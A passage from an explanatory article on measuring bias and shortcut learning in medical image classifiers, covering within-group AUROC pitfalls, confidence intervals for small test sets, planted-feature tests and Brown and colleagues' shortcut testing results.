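Reporting only the AUROC within each group can also be misleading. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which suggests it worked slightly better for Black defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the model gave the Black defendant the lower risk score only 60% of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81%. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) gives the same warning about comparing AUROCs between groups of patients.

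*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of failure in models that detect toxic comments. If a model gives higher scores to all comments that mention an identity group, the AUROC within that group can stay high, but harmless comments about the group may outrank toxic comments about other subjects. If the model can't tell toxic from harmless comments within the group, the AUROC there falls, but the model can still rank the group's comments well against other comments. Shifting the group's scores can fix only the first failure. With drains, researchers would need both within-group AUROCs and the aligned and conflicting ones to tell these failures apart.

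### How much can 25 images show?

Splitting the test images into groups makes every score less certain. If a model classifies 20 of 25 images correctly, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval (a standard confidence interval for proportions) runs from about 61% to 91%. With 400 correct out of 500, the interval would run from about 76% to 83%.

AUROCs have the same problem. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.73 measured on 25 sick and 25 healthy patients has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.87. The improvement from 0.226 to 0.73 is far too large to be sampling noise. But recalibration's lead over CDAN, 0.73 to 0.68, could easily be noise, even though testing both methods on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

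The standard deviations that Kina and Petersen report don't settle this. For the recalibrated MedImageInsight classifier, the conflicting AUROC varied by only about 0.002 between runs. If all the runs used the same 100 test images, this figure includes variation from training but not from the choice of patients.

To get more real conflicting cases, researchers have to find more patients who have an untreated pneumothorax or who have a drain for another reason. In a planted test, they can make as many conflicting cases as they have images. Müller and Berens started with 500 retinal test scans without the filter, each of which can be tested with and without it. But to invert the correlation between sex and effusion in their X-rays, they had to discard images. Planting a feature doesn't add patients, though. The 500 scans came from 225 people, so they contain less independent information than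 scans from 500 people would.

Researchers also need a test without the planted feature, because the feature can damage the image, as noise did in the tests by Boland and colleagues. All the networks in that study, including the one trained without artefacts, did better on clean images than on balanced images with the artefact. A lower score on a balanced planted test therefore does not by itself show that a network relies on the planted feature.

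### Testing for a shortcut by changing the model

Balanced test sets can reveal a gap between groups without explaining it. A network may miss more patients who have no drain because it relies on drains or because those cases are harder to see. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, keep the test images the same and vary how much information about an attribute, such as age, the model encodes in its internal representation. They then check whether the performance gap changes with it.

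They did this for pleural effusion in the NIH X-rays in four steps:

1. They trained a network to predict effusion and age from the same internal representation. A setting determined whether training made age easier or harder to recognise there. They used 25 values of this setting and trained five networks with each.
2. They froze each network and trained a simple predictor to estimate age from its representation. A larger error means that the network encodes less information about age. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years.
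3. They measured how much each network's rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. They call this measure separation, and a value of zero means no steady change with age.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the age error and separation, leaving out networks with an AUROC below 0.8.

If age is acting as a shortcut, networks that encode less age information should have smaller gaps, which gives a negative correlation. Brown and colleagues also tested effusion with an amplified correlation and with the age difference removed, and acne in a separate collection of skin images:

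| Task and training data | Difference in average age between classes | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, amplified correlation | 11.2 years | −0.67 | <0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Removed | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The effusion results follow the expected pattern. The amplified data also seemed better than the original data, with an average AUROC of 0.901 compared with 0.882, but the differences between age groups became much larger. Making age harder to recognise roughly halved those differences and reduced AUROC only slightly.

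The networks detected acne considerably less often in older patients. The method also tests whether encoding age causes such a gap, and changing how much age information the networks encoded had no statistically significant effect on it. Brown and colleagues conclude that age was probably not the main cause. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less reliable for them. But the correlation for acne is almost as large as the one for the original effusion data, and the two p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 cut-off, so the evidence against an age shortcut in acne is weak.

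Shortcut testing also adds to the common practice of checking what a network encodes. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit that combines several ways of detecting shortcuts, notes that sensitive attributes are often recoverable from a network's representation, but Brown and colleagues found that recoverability doesn't show how much harm the attribute does. Among effusion networks with age-prediction errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance changed by about 2% per decade of life after training on balanced data, but by 47% after training on the amplified data.

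The test can also find better models. When Brown and colleagues trained networks to predict an enlarged heart in CheXpert, the gap between Black and white patients depended strongly on how much information about race the networks encoded. Some of the networks had a smaller gap than the baseline and performed just as well.

Shortcut testing indicates whether a shortcut is present, but not how strong it is. It needs labels for the attribute and networks that encode widely different amounts of information about it. It also measures error rates at a fixed threshold, so a shift in one group's scores can look the same as poorer disease detection in that group. Brown and colleagues warn that small subgroups can make the results misleading, so a drain test set with only 25 images per group would be poorly suited to shortcut testing.
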